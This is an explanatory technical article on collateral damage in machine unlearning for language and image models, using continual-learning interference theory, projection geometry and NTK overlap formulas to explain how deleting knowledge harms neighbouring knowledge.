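# Collateral Damage in Machine Unlearning, Explained by the Theory of Interference in Continual Learning

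## What is knowledge deletion, and what counts as collateral damage?

Machine unlearning, or deletion, means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer holds or uses chosen knowledge, without training a replacement from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to around 2016 and to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Developers have since tried to use it to remove copyrighted works and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning usually also harms knowledge that was not the target, and this harm is called collateral damage. For example, a model that has lost one author's biography may also answer questions about other authors less well.

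A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each input, every layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. An output also has a gradient, defined the same way, which will matter more here than the gradient of the loss.

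Each parameter helps compute many outputs, and nothing in the model resembles a database record. Bogen and colleagues stress that engineers have no clean way to find one training example in the parameters and remove it.

### The forget set and the retraining reference

The forget set holds the examples whose influence unlearning should remove. The retain set holds the rest of the training data, on which the model's behaviour should not change. Neighbouring knowledge is untargeted knowledge that resembles the forget set in meaning or in the activations it produces.

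The usual standard of success is the retraining reference, the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this formally in *Position*. Training is partly random, for instance in the starting parameters, so a dataset determines a probability distribution over models rather than a single model. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same distribution as a model trained only on the retain set. Approximate unlearning only requires the distance between the two distributions, measured on either parameters or behaviour, to stay below some tolerance.

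Large networks can be overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways. If the original model already fits every retained example perfectly, it is one of the best possible models for the retain set, so a definition of deletion that requires only the best fit to that set would count leaving the model unchanged as a success. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) rules this out by choosing the simplest model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest parameters overall.

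### How the common methods work

Retraining a large language model for every request costs too much, so most methods start from the existing parameters and adjust them.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, on the theory that this undoes the original learning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why it tends to diverge. The loss has no upper limit, and in a simple classifier the gradient does not shrink once the model has stopped giving the forgotten answer, so each further step moves the parameters about as far as the last. In their experiments with language models, the output soon turned to gibberish.

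Random labelling replaces the correct labels in the forget set with randomly drawn ones and then trains in the ordinary way. With two classes and labels drawn by a fair coin, this pushes the model, on average, towards a probability of one half. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove that if a linear classifier's parameters also shrink slightly at each step, training for long enough leads it, on average, to assign that probability to every input. Retraining without the forget set would not produce this result.

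Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gradient ascent with a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, keeping only the worse ones. Write p for the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ for the probability the original model gave it. The loss to minimize is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive constant. The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). The weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18. As β approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

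Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, changes a model's answers indirectly by altering its activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes its loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between the activations on forget-set text and a random vector of chosen length, and the second is the squared distance between the activations on retained text and those of the original model. Minimizing the sum scrambles the activations on forget-set text while keeping those on retained text close to the original model's. The length of the random vector needs tuning, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that sets it from the size of the forget-set activations.

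Any of these methods can run on the forget set alone or together with fine-tuning on retained data. The fine-tuning can add either the ordinary loss on retained examples or a penalty on the difference between the new model's output probabilities and the original's. RMU normally includes a retain term, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied its forget and retain terms separately. A penalty on departures from the original model pushes the new model to keep the original's behaviour, even on inputs where retraining might have changed it.

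### Damage compared with what?

There are therefore two baselines for collateral damage. One compares the unlearned model with the original model, and the other compares it with the retraining reference. For any set of untargeted questions, the two measurements differ by a fixed amount:

(original − unlearned) = (reference − unlearned) + (original − reference),

where each word stands for that model's accuracy. The last bracket is what retraining itself would cost. It does not depend on the unlearning method, and it need not be zero.

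Dolgova and Stich provide a case in which the gap between the two baselines is plainly large. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and deleted part of the class "couch". A model retrained without half of the couch photographs recognized 49.6% of couches it had never seen. A model retrained without 90% of them recognized 17.8%. No unlearning method had been used on either model, and the second did worse because it had fewer couches to learn from. A model trained on all the couches would presumably do better than both, so a deletion method that removed 90% of them and scored exactly 17.8% would look harmful compared with the original model but faultless compared with the retrained one.

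The two comparisons can also disagree in the opposite direction. In the 90% case, the original model scored 39.6% on unseen couches after further training on only the retained photographs. Compared with the original model, that would count as preserved knowledge. Compared with the retrained model, it is 21.8 points too high, which suggests that the deleted photographs still have influence.

The same can happen with skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no permission to use. If that data improved the model's mathematics in general, a correctly unlearned model must get worse at mathematics, even on problems outside the forget set. Conversely, if a deleted fact also appears in the retained data, the retrained model can still state it, so a correctly unlearned model should too.

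The right baseline depends on the purpose. If a company must erase someone's data, that person can expect a model like one retrained without it. A user who already relies on the model will compare it with the original and notice any change. Dolgova and Stich count only the degradation that retraining would have avoided as collateral damage. This seems a fairer way to judge a method, since it excludes losses that follow from the deletion request itself.

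The fairer measurement is often infeasible, though. It is feasible on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, because experimenters add the biographies in a short round of fine-tuning and can repeat that round without some of them. It is rarely feasible for facts that a language model learned from the web. For example, *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) deletes Wikipedia passages from a model and compares its predictions of other passages before and after the deletion, which is an original-model measurement. When the target is a whole domain, such as hazardous biology, nobody has specified which training examples to remove, so there is no definite reference model to retrain.

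### Removing knowledge and suppressing its output

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both often called unlearning. Removal eliminates the influence of training data on the parameters, while suppression makes a model, or the system around it, less likely to produce certain content. Neither guarantees the other. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Filtering a model's output leaves the training data's influence on its parameters unchanged.

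The methods described above don't fit neatly into either category. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, treats gradient ascent as the typical removal method because its parameter changes are intended to remove knowledge. Yoon and colleagues also sort methods by their aim, but they class both gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of likely outputs, and methods like RMU as obfuscation. They reserve the name "machine unlearning" for deletion that at least approximately matches the retrained model, which none of these methods guarantees. Comparing results with the retrained model is a more useful way to judge them than either set of labels.

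There is direct evidence that unlearning can suppress knowledge without deleting it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It located features specific to the forgotten class in the middle layers, then strengthened them while the model was running, without retraining it. For most of the methods, this brought back much of the forgotten class, so the information had stayed in the activations and only the final decision had changed. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) tests whether changing one constant in the output layer of a much smaller network revives a silenced feature, and finds that it does in some cases but not in others.

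The same doubt applies to collateral damage. A drop in accuracy on a fact the network should have kept doesn't by itself show whether the network has lost the fact or just can't express it. A lost fact would have to be taught again, but a small adjustment might recover one the network can't express.

### The parallel with continual learning

Continual learning is the training of one network on a sequence of tasks, without full access to the data from earlier ones. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting: learning a new task can make performance on old ones collapse. Bogen and colleagues place targeted unlearning and this unwanted kind of forgetting on a single spectrum. Continual learning is meant to add knowledge and unlearning to remove it, but in both cases an engineer updates the network for one purpose and hopes to leave the rest of its behaviour intact. If an update made for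 one input also changes the output for another, that unwanted change is called interference.

To a first approximation, a single formula describes it. Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, ∇f(x) for the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, and Δθ for the change in the parameters. Then

change in f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula doesn't depend on the reason for the update, so theory developed for learning can carry over to deletion.

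As an example, suppose a model has two parameters, which start at (2, 1), and its output is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is then the input (x₁, x₂). We want the model to forget input F and keep inputs A and B. The deletion moves the parameters by (−0.5, 0), which lowers the output for F.

| Input | Gradient | Output before | Change | Output after |
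|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (forget) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A (keep) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B (keep) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

The gradient for A is at right angles (orthogonal) to the update, so the output for A does not change. The simplest measure of overlap between two gradients is their cosine, which is 0.6 for B and F. All three gradients have length 1, so the output for B changes by 60% of the amount intended for F.

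Raising the second parameter by 0.375 repairs the damage to B, returning it to 2.0, and leaves F at 1.5, but it also raises A from 1.0 to 1.375. If A and B must both stay exactly where they are, F cannot be deleted at all, because protecting A forbids any change to the second parameter and protecting B then forbids any change to the first. Methods that confine updates to directions orthogonal to the retained gradients therefore need a network in which those gradients do not span the whole parameter space.

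The formula is exact for this toy model because the output is linear in the parameters. Block and colleagues point out that for a real network it holds only for small changes. For example, if the output is θ₁² and θ₁ starts at zero, the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change for a step of any size. A step of 0.1 changes the output by only 0.01, but a step of 1 changes it by 1.

Wang and colleagues use a version of the formula for losses. They take the dot product of the gradient of the loss on retained data and the gradient of the unlearning objective, a method they credit to a 2017 continual learning study by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Since each step moves against the objective's gradient, a negative product predicts that the retained loss will rise. This version separates harmful changes from harmless ones, but it can miss harm to outputs that were already correct. If 2.0 was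 the correct answer for B in the table, the squared error on B and its gradient were both zero before the deletion, so the loss version predicts no harm from any update. Yet the output for B fell by 0.3, which raised its squared error to 0.09.

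## How far does the damage spread?

Since each parameter helps compute many outputs, a deletion could in principle damage anything a model has learned. In most measurements, the damage is worst near the forget set and fades with distance, though not to zero. How quickly it fades depends on the deletion method and on how distance is defined.

### Damage within a topic and beyond it

To measure the spread, Su and colleagues grouped Wikipedia passages by topic with a clustering algorithm, which gave ten well-separated clusters. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster and deleted each of the 100 sets separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the scores of the words to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions.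 They compared every unlearned model with the original on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster and on passages from the other nine clusters.

The main measure was perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words of a text. A model that gives every word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. The ratio of perplexity after deletion to perplexity before it shows the change, with 1 meaning no change. With gradient ascent on Llama, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same topic and 2.42 on other topics. At a ratio of 2.42, each word keeps, on average, about 41% of its former probability. The order was the same for both models and all three methods.

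NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage than gradient ascent. One likely reason is that gradient ascent ran without a retain term, so nothing in its training objective preserved performance on other data. But NPO and UNDIAL also had far less effect on the forget set, raising its perplexity by only 5% to 65%. A method that has little effect on the forget set will usually have little effect on other data too, so low damage alone doesn't show that a method is more precise.

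Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages to test whether the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent had also lost the ability to answer questions.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

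Perplexity rose fivefold while the multiple-choice score fell only 9.3 points because the two measure different things. In a multiple-choice question, the right option only has to score higher than the others. If its probability falls from 40% to 8% while that of the next most likely option falls from 20% to 4%, the model's answer is still correct. Perplexity depends on every word of a passage, including words that carry style rather than facts. It also has no upper limit, so a few badly damaged passages can raise the average. This probably happened here, since some passages had very large ratios with gradient ascent.

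Accuracy fell almost as much outside the topic (2.9 points) as inside it (3.6 points). The deletion also looks weak, since the model still answered more than half of the questions about the forget set. This check covered only one combination of model and method, so it can't establish how well perplexity tracks lost knowledge in general.

### Predicting damage before deletion

To compare deletions of different strength, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the amount of forgetting:

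ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

A ρ of 0 means the deletion had no effect on the evaluation set, and a ρ of 1 means it harmed the evaluation set as much as the forget set. The average ratios for gradient ascent on Llama give a ρ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, so the method was not very selective. The measure is unstable when the model has forgotten little. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5%, a 1% change on the evaluation set moves ρ by 0.2.

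Su and colleagues then tried to predict ρ without running the deletion. They computed 80 features from the texts, such as the length and variety of the passages in each set and the distance between the two sets. They measured distance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate language model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They trained three kinds of predictor on nine of the topics and kept the tenth for a final test. To cross-validate within the nine, they trained each kind on eight topics and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for every topic. The table gives the cross-validation and final-test scores for the kind of predictor that did best in cross-validation. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

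| Model and method | R² in cross-validation | R² on the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

These predictions are useful given that they take little more computation than reading the data, but they are less reliable on a new topic, except those for UNDIAL. Choosing the best predictor after seeing the results would raise the score for gradient ascent on Qwen from 0.50 to 0.75, but a developer would have to choose beforehand.

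The distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set was by far the most informative feature. The further apart they were, the smaller the damage. Features that compared the two sets mattered more than features of the evaluation set alone. Forget sets with longer passages also tended to cause more damage.

Distance explained only part of the damage. In a control experiment on Llama, Su and colleagues predicted the ranking of damage using only features of the two averages. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, compared with 0.54 using all 80 features, and 0.35 for NPO, compared with 0.56. For UNDIAL, the two were about equal, at roughly 0.6. Elsewhere they report rank correlations as high as 0.93 for their full predictor, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the lower ones are the safer guide.

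### Closeness in topic and in form

It is hard to see where the damage fades with only three levels of distance. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used a much finer scale. They took 584 topics from the WMDP questions on hazardous biology, ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions from the articles. For influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include the one on influenza A virus. Articles ranked between 250 and 500 cover general subjects such as herd immunity, and those beyond 500 are unrelated.

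The original model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, was about equally accurate at every distance from the target. All eight deletion methods tested lowered its accuracy most near the target, and with most methods accuracy recovered further away. Two methods caused steep losses at every distance. One of them was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data, so including a retain term does not guarantee that damage stays near the target. The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. For ELM, which trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, the curves of accuracy against distance were nearly identical on four models.

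Some of the loss near the target is intended. For example, one of the articles closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about anthrax weaponization, which a developer removing hazardous biology would presumably want the model to forget. But accuracy fell much less on questions about the closest articles than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts.

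Collateral damage also depends on how questions are worded, as Chang and Lee found in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025). They deleted facts about ten famous people and, in a second experiment, about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. If the forget set contains J. K. Rowling's date of birth, for example, they compare the effect on questions about other writers, questions about people connected with Rowling, such as the actor Emma Watson, and questions with the same sentence pattern about unrelated people, such as Nelson Mandela's date of birth. Performance dropped most on questions with the same sentence pattern, and it dropped even more when those questions were also about someone with the same profession or a personal connection. Including questions with the same pattern in the retained data protected such questions best, and it protected the other questions about as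 well as retained data chosen by profession or connection.

A distance based on the model's activations could cover both kinds of closeness. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports more damage to retained examples whose activations were closer to the forget set's, measuring damage by how much the wording of the answers changed from the original model's. Dolgova and Stich found that departures from the retraining reference also concentrate near the forget set, so the pattern doesn't depend on using the original model as the baseline.

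### Which concepts suffer in image models

Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, tested whether similarity determines the damage. If it did, a developer could predict what deleting a concept would harm by listing its closest relatives. Using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, they separately deleted 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene with each of three methods, producing 900 unlearned models. Each model then generated images of all 100 concepts in its category, so they could measure the damage to the 99 that should have stayed.

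None of four measures of similarity predicted the damage well across all categories and methods. The measures were based on the concepts' names, images of them, the model's activations, and shared attributes such as occupation. One of the stronger relationships, for scenes deleted with a method called SPARE, had an absolute correlation of 0.278, so similarity accounted for less than 8% of the variation in damage. A more flexible predictor did no better than the best single measure.

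Similarity was more useful for finding one class likely to be damaged. When SPARE deleted a scene, the most similar other scene was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. For another method, MUNBa, the result was barely better than chance. Results also varied between individual deletions. Deleting the giant schnauzer did the most harm to the four breeds most similar to it, but deleting the indoor ice rink harmed boxing rings more than waterfalls, although waterfalls had the higher similarity score.

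Some of this unpredictability is measurement noise. Benitez Pereira and colleagues generated only four images of each concept per model, and for people and scenes they mistakenly used different random starting points before and after deletion. Noise weakens correlations, so the true relationship may be stronger than the measured one. Chance could also account for the 2.7% of deletions in which similar concepts appeared to benefit, because the study covered 900 models and used several similarity measures.

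Su and colleagues succeeded at prediction, but their task was different. They predicted average damage to sets of passages on widely separated topics. Averaging reduces noise, and a wide range of distances makes a trend easier to detect. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried to rank individual concepts within one category, where everything is fairly similar. Similarity may be good enough to identify a subject area at risk but not the specific concepts in it that will suffer.

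An experiment in *I-CARE* with a single deletion also shows that damage to a scene can change while its similarity to the deleted scene stays the same. When SPARE deleted the football field and the retained data contained no sports scenes, the score for how well images of indoor basketball courts matched their description fell by 15.5. When the retained data contained only sports scenes, the score fell by less than 0.1.

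### Damage that average scores hide

Developers often check for collateral damage with a broad benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. The average score can hide serious local damage. A drop of 1.1 points could mean accuracy fell by 1.1 points on every subject, or that it fell by 55 points on 2% of the questions and stayed the same on the rest.

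In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of local damage. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer. To search near the forget set, they generated harmless questions from its keywords and had a language model rate the answers from 1 to 10. They tested a model from which RMU had removed hazardous biology. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but 45.7% of its answers to the harmless questions got the lowest rating, compared with none of the original model's. The answers rated lowest were usually incomplete or gibberish. For example, the unlearned model could not coherently explain how virology relates to fields such as medicine.

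Ko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. On the resulting set, 98.7% of the RMU model's answers got the lowest rating. The search kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers, so this figure shows that such questions exist but not how common they are. The 45.7% figure is a better indication of the damage near the forget set because the search for its questions didn't use the unlearned model's answers, but it is based on only 105 questions.

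The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took another model, unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent, and fine-tuned it on the questions it had failed. Its answers to questions near the forget set recovered fully, but a new search found new holes. The share of harmful answers on the forget set also rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on the fine-tuning objective. Ko and colleagues also tried adding the failed questions to the retained data and repeating the unlearning from the start. The share of nearby questions with the lowest rating was 38.5% at first, then 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% after each of three rounds.

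The same problem appears in models that handle images as well as text. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), You, Chen and colleagues took general patterns, such as step-by-step instructions, from the answers in a forget set of unsafe material and applied them to prompts on harmless topics. After deletion with RMU, the average rating of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to these prompts fell by more than 79%, while its scores on standard benchmarks fell only modestly. The prompts shared the forget set's form but not its topic, so the result fits Chang and Lee's finding about sentence patterns.

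### From similarity to cause

An earlier study of image classifiers had already linked difficult deletions to overlap between the two sets. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured this overlap with an entanglement score, computed from the activations just before the output layer:

ES = (V_R + V_S) / [½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)].

Here μ_R and μ_S are the average activations of the retain and forget sets, and μ is the average over all the training data. V_R and V_S are the average squared distances of the examples in each set from that set's average. The score is high when the examples are widely scattered but the averages of the two sets are close together.

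Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the entanglement scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Even at the lowest score, the scatter was hundreds of times the separation, so all three sets had heavy overlap. All the methods did worse at high entanglement than at low, and random labelling and a related method did very badly.

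They scored unlearning by how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matched the retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and unseen test images. They subtracted each of the three accuracy gaps from 1 and multiplied the results. With gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the score would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. A low score can therefore come from incomplete forgetting as well as from collateral damage.

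Zhao and colleagues varied the entanglement by choosing images at different distances from the average activations, but those images may also differ in other ways, such as in how typical they are of their class. Comparisons between language topics have the same weakness, because passages on one topic share vocabulary and sentence patterns and often come from the same documents. Any of these could explain why damage increases with similarity in meaning.

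The organization of the training text affects unlearning, according to Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught language models invented biographical facts and then tried to delete some of them. Deletion was much harder when the facts to forget and the facts to keep had appeared in the same paragraphs, and easier when each fact in a paragraph had its own sentence. The facts were the same in both cases, so similarity in meaning cannot explain the difference. But the results do not show what the change in wording did inside the network. Testing whether shared representations cause the damage requires an experiment that directly varies how much the representations are shared.

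## When does new learning overwrite old learning?

In the simplest models of continual learning, we can set the overlap exactly and calculate the resulting damage, whereas in a trained network it is hard to vary overlap without changing other things too. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse a linear model in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* The model's output is the dot product of the parameters and the input, so the gradient of the output is the input, as in the two-parameter example above. Forgetting is the error on earlier tasks that reappears after the model has learned later ones.

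### Learning as projection

A task here is a set of inputs with a target output for each. Evron and colleagues assume that the model is overparameterized and that training on each task runs until the error is zero. Each gradient descent step is a combination of the task's inputs, so training never moves the parameters in a direction orthogonal to all of them. Of all the parameter settings that fit the new task, training therefore ends at the one closest to the starting point.

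The most important assumption is that a single parameter setting, w*, fits all the tasks at once. This rules out contradictions, such as a photograph that one task labels "cat" and another labels "dog". Evron and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for very wide networks and for noiseless data. They also assume that w* has a length of at most 1 and that the inputs are not too large, which for a task with one example means a length of at most 1. The limit on w* matters, while the limit on the inputs only fixes the scale.

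Let e = w − w* be the difference between the current parameters and the shared solution. The model is wrong about an input x by x · e, so it fits a task perfectly when e is orthogonal to all of the task's inputs. These orthogonal directions form the task's null space. Since training makes the smallest change that achieves a perfect fit, it removes the part of e that lies along the task's inputs and leaves the rest alone:

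e after training = P · (e before training),

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the null space of the new task.

A projection cannot make a vector longer, so no task moves the parameters further from w*. Forgetting still happens because, although e has no component along the old inputs after the old task, the projection for the new task can change e's direction and give it such a component again.

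### Two tasks with one example each

Suppose the old task has the input (1, 0) with target 0, and the new task has the input (0.6, 0.8) with target 0.8. The parameters w* = (0, 1) fit both tasks. If the parameters start at (0, 0), the model already fits the old task, but its output for the new input is 0, which is 0.8 too low. The smallest step that corrects this is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64). After this step, the output for the old input is 0.48 instead of 0, a squared error of about 0.23. The step has made the model worse at the old task even though it reduced the distance from the parameters to w* from 1 to 0.6.

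The general case works the same way. Let both inputs have length 1, with an angle θ between them.

1. After the old task, e is orthogonal to the old input. In the worst case its length is still 1.
2. The component of e along the new input then has size sin θ, so the model misses the new target by sin θ.
3. Training corrects the miss by moving the parameters a distance sin θ along the new input.
4. A fraction cos θ of that movement lies along the old input, so the old output changes by sin θ · cos θ.

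Squaring the change gives the worst-case forgetting of the old task:

cos²θ · sin²θ.

This is about 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 45 degrees and 0.03 at 80 degrees. Evron and colleagues average the loss over both tasks, which halves these numbers because the loss on the new task is zero.

The factor cos θ is the overlap between the inputs, and sin θ is the residual, the gap between the new target and what the model predicts before it starts on the new task. Learning an orthogonal task causes no forgetting because the overlap is zero and the update cannot affect the old output, while learning an identical task causes none because the residual is zero and there is no update. Forgetting is equal at 10 and 80 degrees. At 10 degrees, the update is only 0.17, but 98% of it carries over to the old output. At 80 degrees, the update is 0.98, but only 17% of it carries over.

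### Larger tasks and longer sequences

When tasks have several examples, each task's inputs span a subspace, and the principal angles between the subspaces replace θ. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions orthogonal to the pairs already chosen. Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting is the largest value of cos²θ · sin²θ over the principal angles, again before averaging. A new task is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the targets, only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

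This condition holds when all of one task's inputs lie in the span of the other task's inputs. If the new inputs lie in the span of the old ones, a model that fits the old task already fits the new one. If the old inputs lie in the span of the new ones, the model may have a lot to learn, but once it fits the new task, it also gives the right answers on the old one.

When training alternates between two tasks, the angle that causes the most forgetting gets smaller with each round. After n rounds, the worst-case forgetting at angle θ is (cos²θ)^(2n−1) · sin²θ, which is highest at 45 degrees after one round, 30 after two and about 13 after ten. Between the first and second rounds, it falls from 0.25 to 0.06 at 45 degrees, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 at 10 degrees. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but it declines slowly because each round removes little of the remaining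 error.

A long sequence of tasks without repetition can cause much more forgetting than one would expect from any pair of tasks in it. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task differs only slightly from the one before. The error vector therefore keeps almost all of its original length, but turns a little with every task until it points along the inputs of the earliest ones. By then the model has forgotten most of what it learned. The construction needs about 7,200 tasks to guarantee an average loss above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. If a fixed set of tasks repeats instead, in a cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero.

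### From linear models to neural networks

The same geometry applies to a neural network in the lazy regime, in which the gradients of its outputs barely change during training. The network then behaves like a linear model that receives the gradient ∇f(x) in place of the input x. These gradients are also called tangent features. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use this approximation to calculate how training on a new task changes a network's outputs on an old one. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the table of dot products between such gradients.)

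They stack the gradients for each task's examples as the rows of a matrix and factor it as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are the task's main directions in parameter space. The numbers in Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly the task's gradients extend along each direction, and U records how much each example contributes. The overlap matrix compares the main directions of the two tasks:

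O = V_oldᵀ V_new.

Each entry of O is the cosine of the angle between one old direction and one new direction. The singular values of O are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks.

For a single new task, the formula for the damage is

change in old outputs = U_old Σ_old O M r.

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- r lists the residuals, the new targets minus the network's outputs before training on them.
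- M converts the residuals into the distance the parameters must move along each main direction of the new task. Without a penalty on parameter size, it divides by the new task's singular values, so an error in a direction with weak gradients needs a larger movement.
- O converts that movement into movement along the old task's main directions.
- Σ_old and U_old convert the result into changes in the individual old outputs.

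Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of this change. If the network fitted the old task perfectly, this equals the squared error that Evron and colleagues use, before averaging. With several new tasks, the changes add up before squaring, so one new task can undo damage from another.

The formula also leads to a simpler upper bound. For one new task,

forgetting ≤ σ² · cos²θ₁ · ‖M r‖²,

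where σ is the largest singular value of the old task, θ₁ is the smallest principal angle and ‖M r‖ is the total distance the parameters move. Forgetting can therefore be large only if the old outputs are sensitive to the parameters, the tasks share a direction closely, and the new task requires a substantial update.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, write the same result directly in terms of gradients:

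change in old outputs = K_on (K_nn + λI)⁻¹ r.

K_on contains the dot products between old and new gradients, K_nn contains those between the new gradients, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the parameters. With one example per task and no penalty, the change is the dot product of the two gradients, divided by the squared length of the new one and multiplied by the residual. In the example above, that is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The formula uses only quantities available before training on the new task begins, so it can forecast the change.

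The forecast is exact if only a final linear layer is trained, while the other layers stay fixed, and the loss is squared error. Hidekel and Raviv confirmed this on large pretrained image transformers, where the predicted and actual changes had the same direction up to rounding error. When other layers change as well, the formula is only an approximation. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the cosine between the predicted and actual changes was still above 0.99, although cosine measures only direction, not size. They also found that between one and six patterns of change across the old outputs accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting (measured as squared change), so damage within one old task can be very uneven.

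### Does similarity make forgetting worse?

Doan and colleagues conclude from their bound that forgetting becomes more likely as tasks align, but Evron and colleagues prove that no forgetting occurs when tasks overlap completely. Both start from essentially the same formula, so they cannot disagree about the mathematics.

Evron and colleagues criticize the bound as loose and give an example. The old task has the single input (1, 0, 0, 0) with target 0.71. The new task repeats that example and adds the input (0, 1, 0, 0), also with target 0.71. The tasks share a direction exactly, so the overlap term in the bound takes its highest value, 1. The parameters have to move by 0.71 to fit the added example, so the bound allows forgetting of up to 0.5. The true forgetting is zero because all of the residual lies in a direction the old task does not use. The bound is loose here because it multiplies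 that residual by the overlap in the direction the tasks share.

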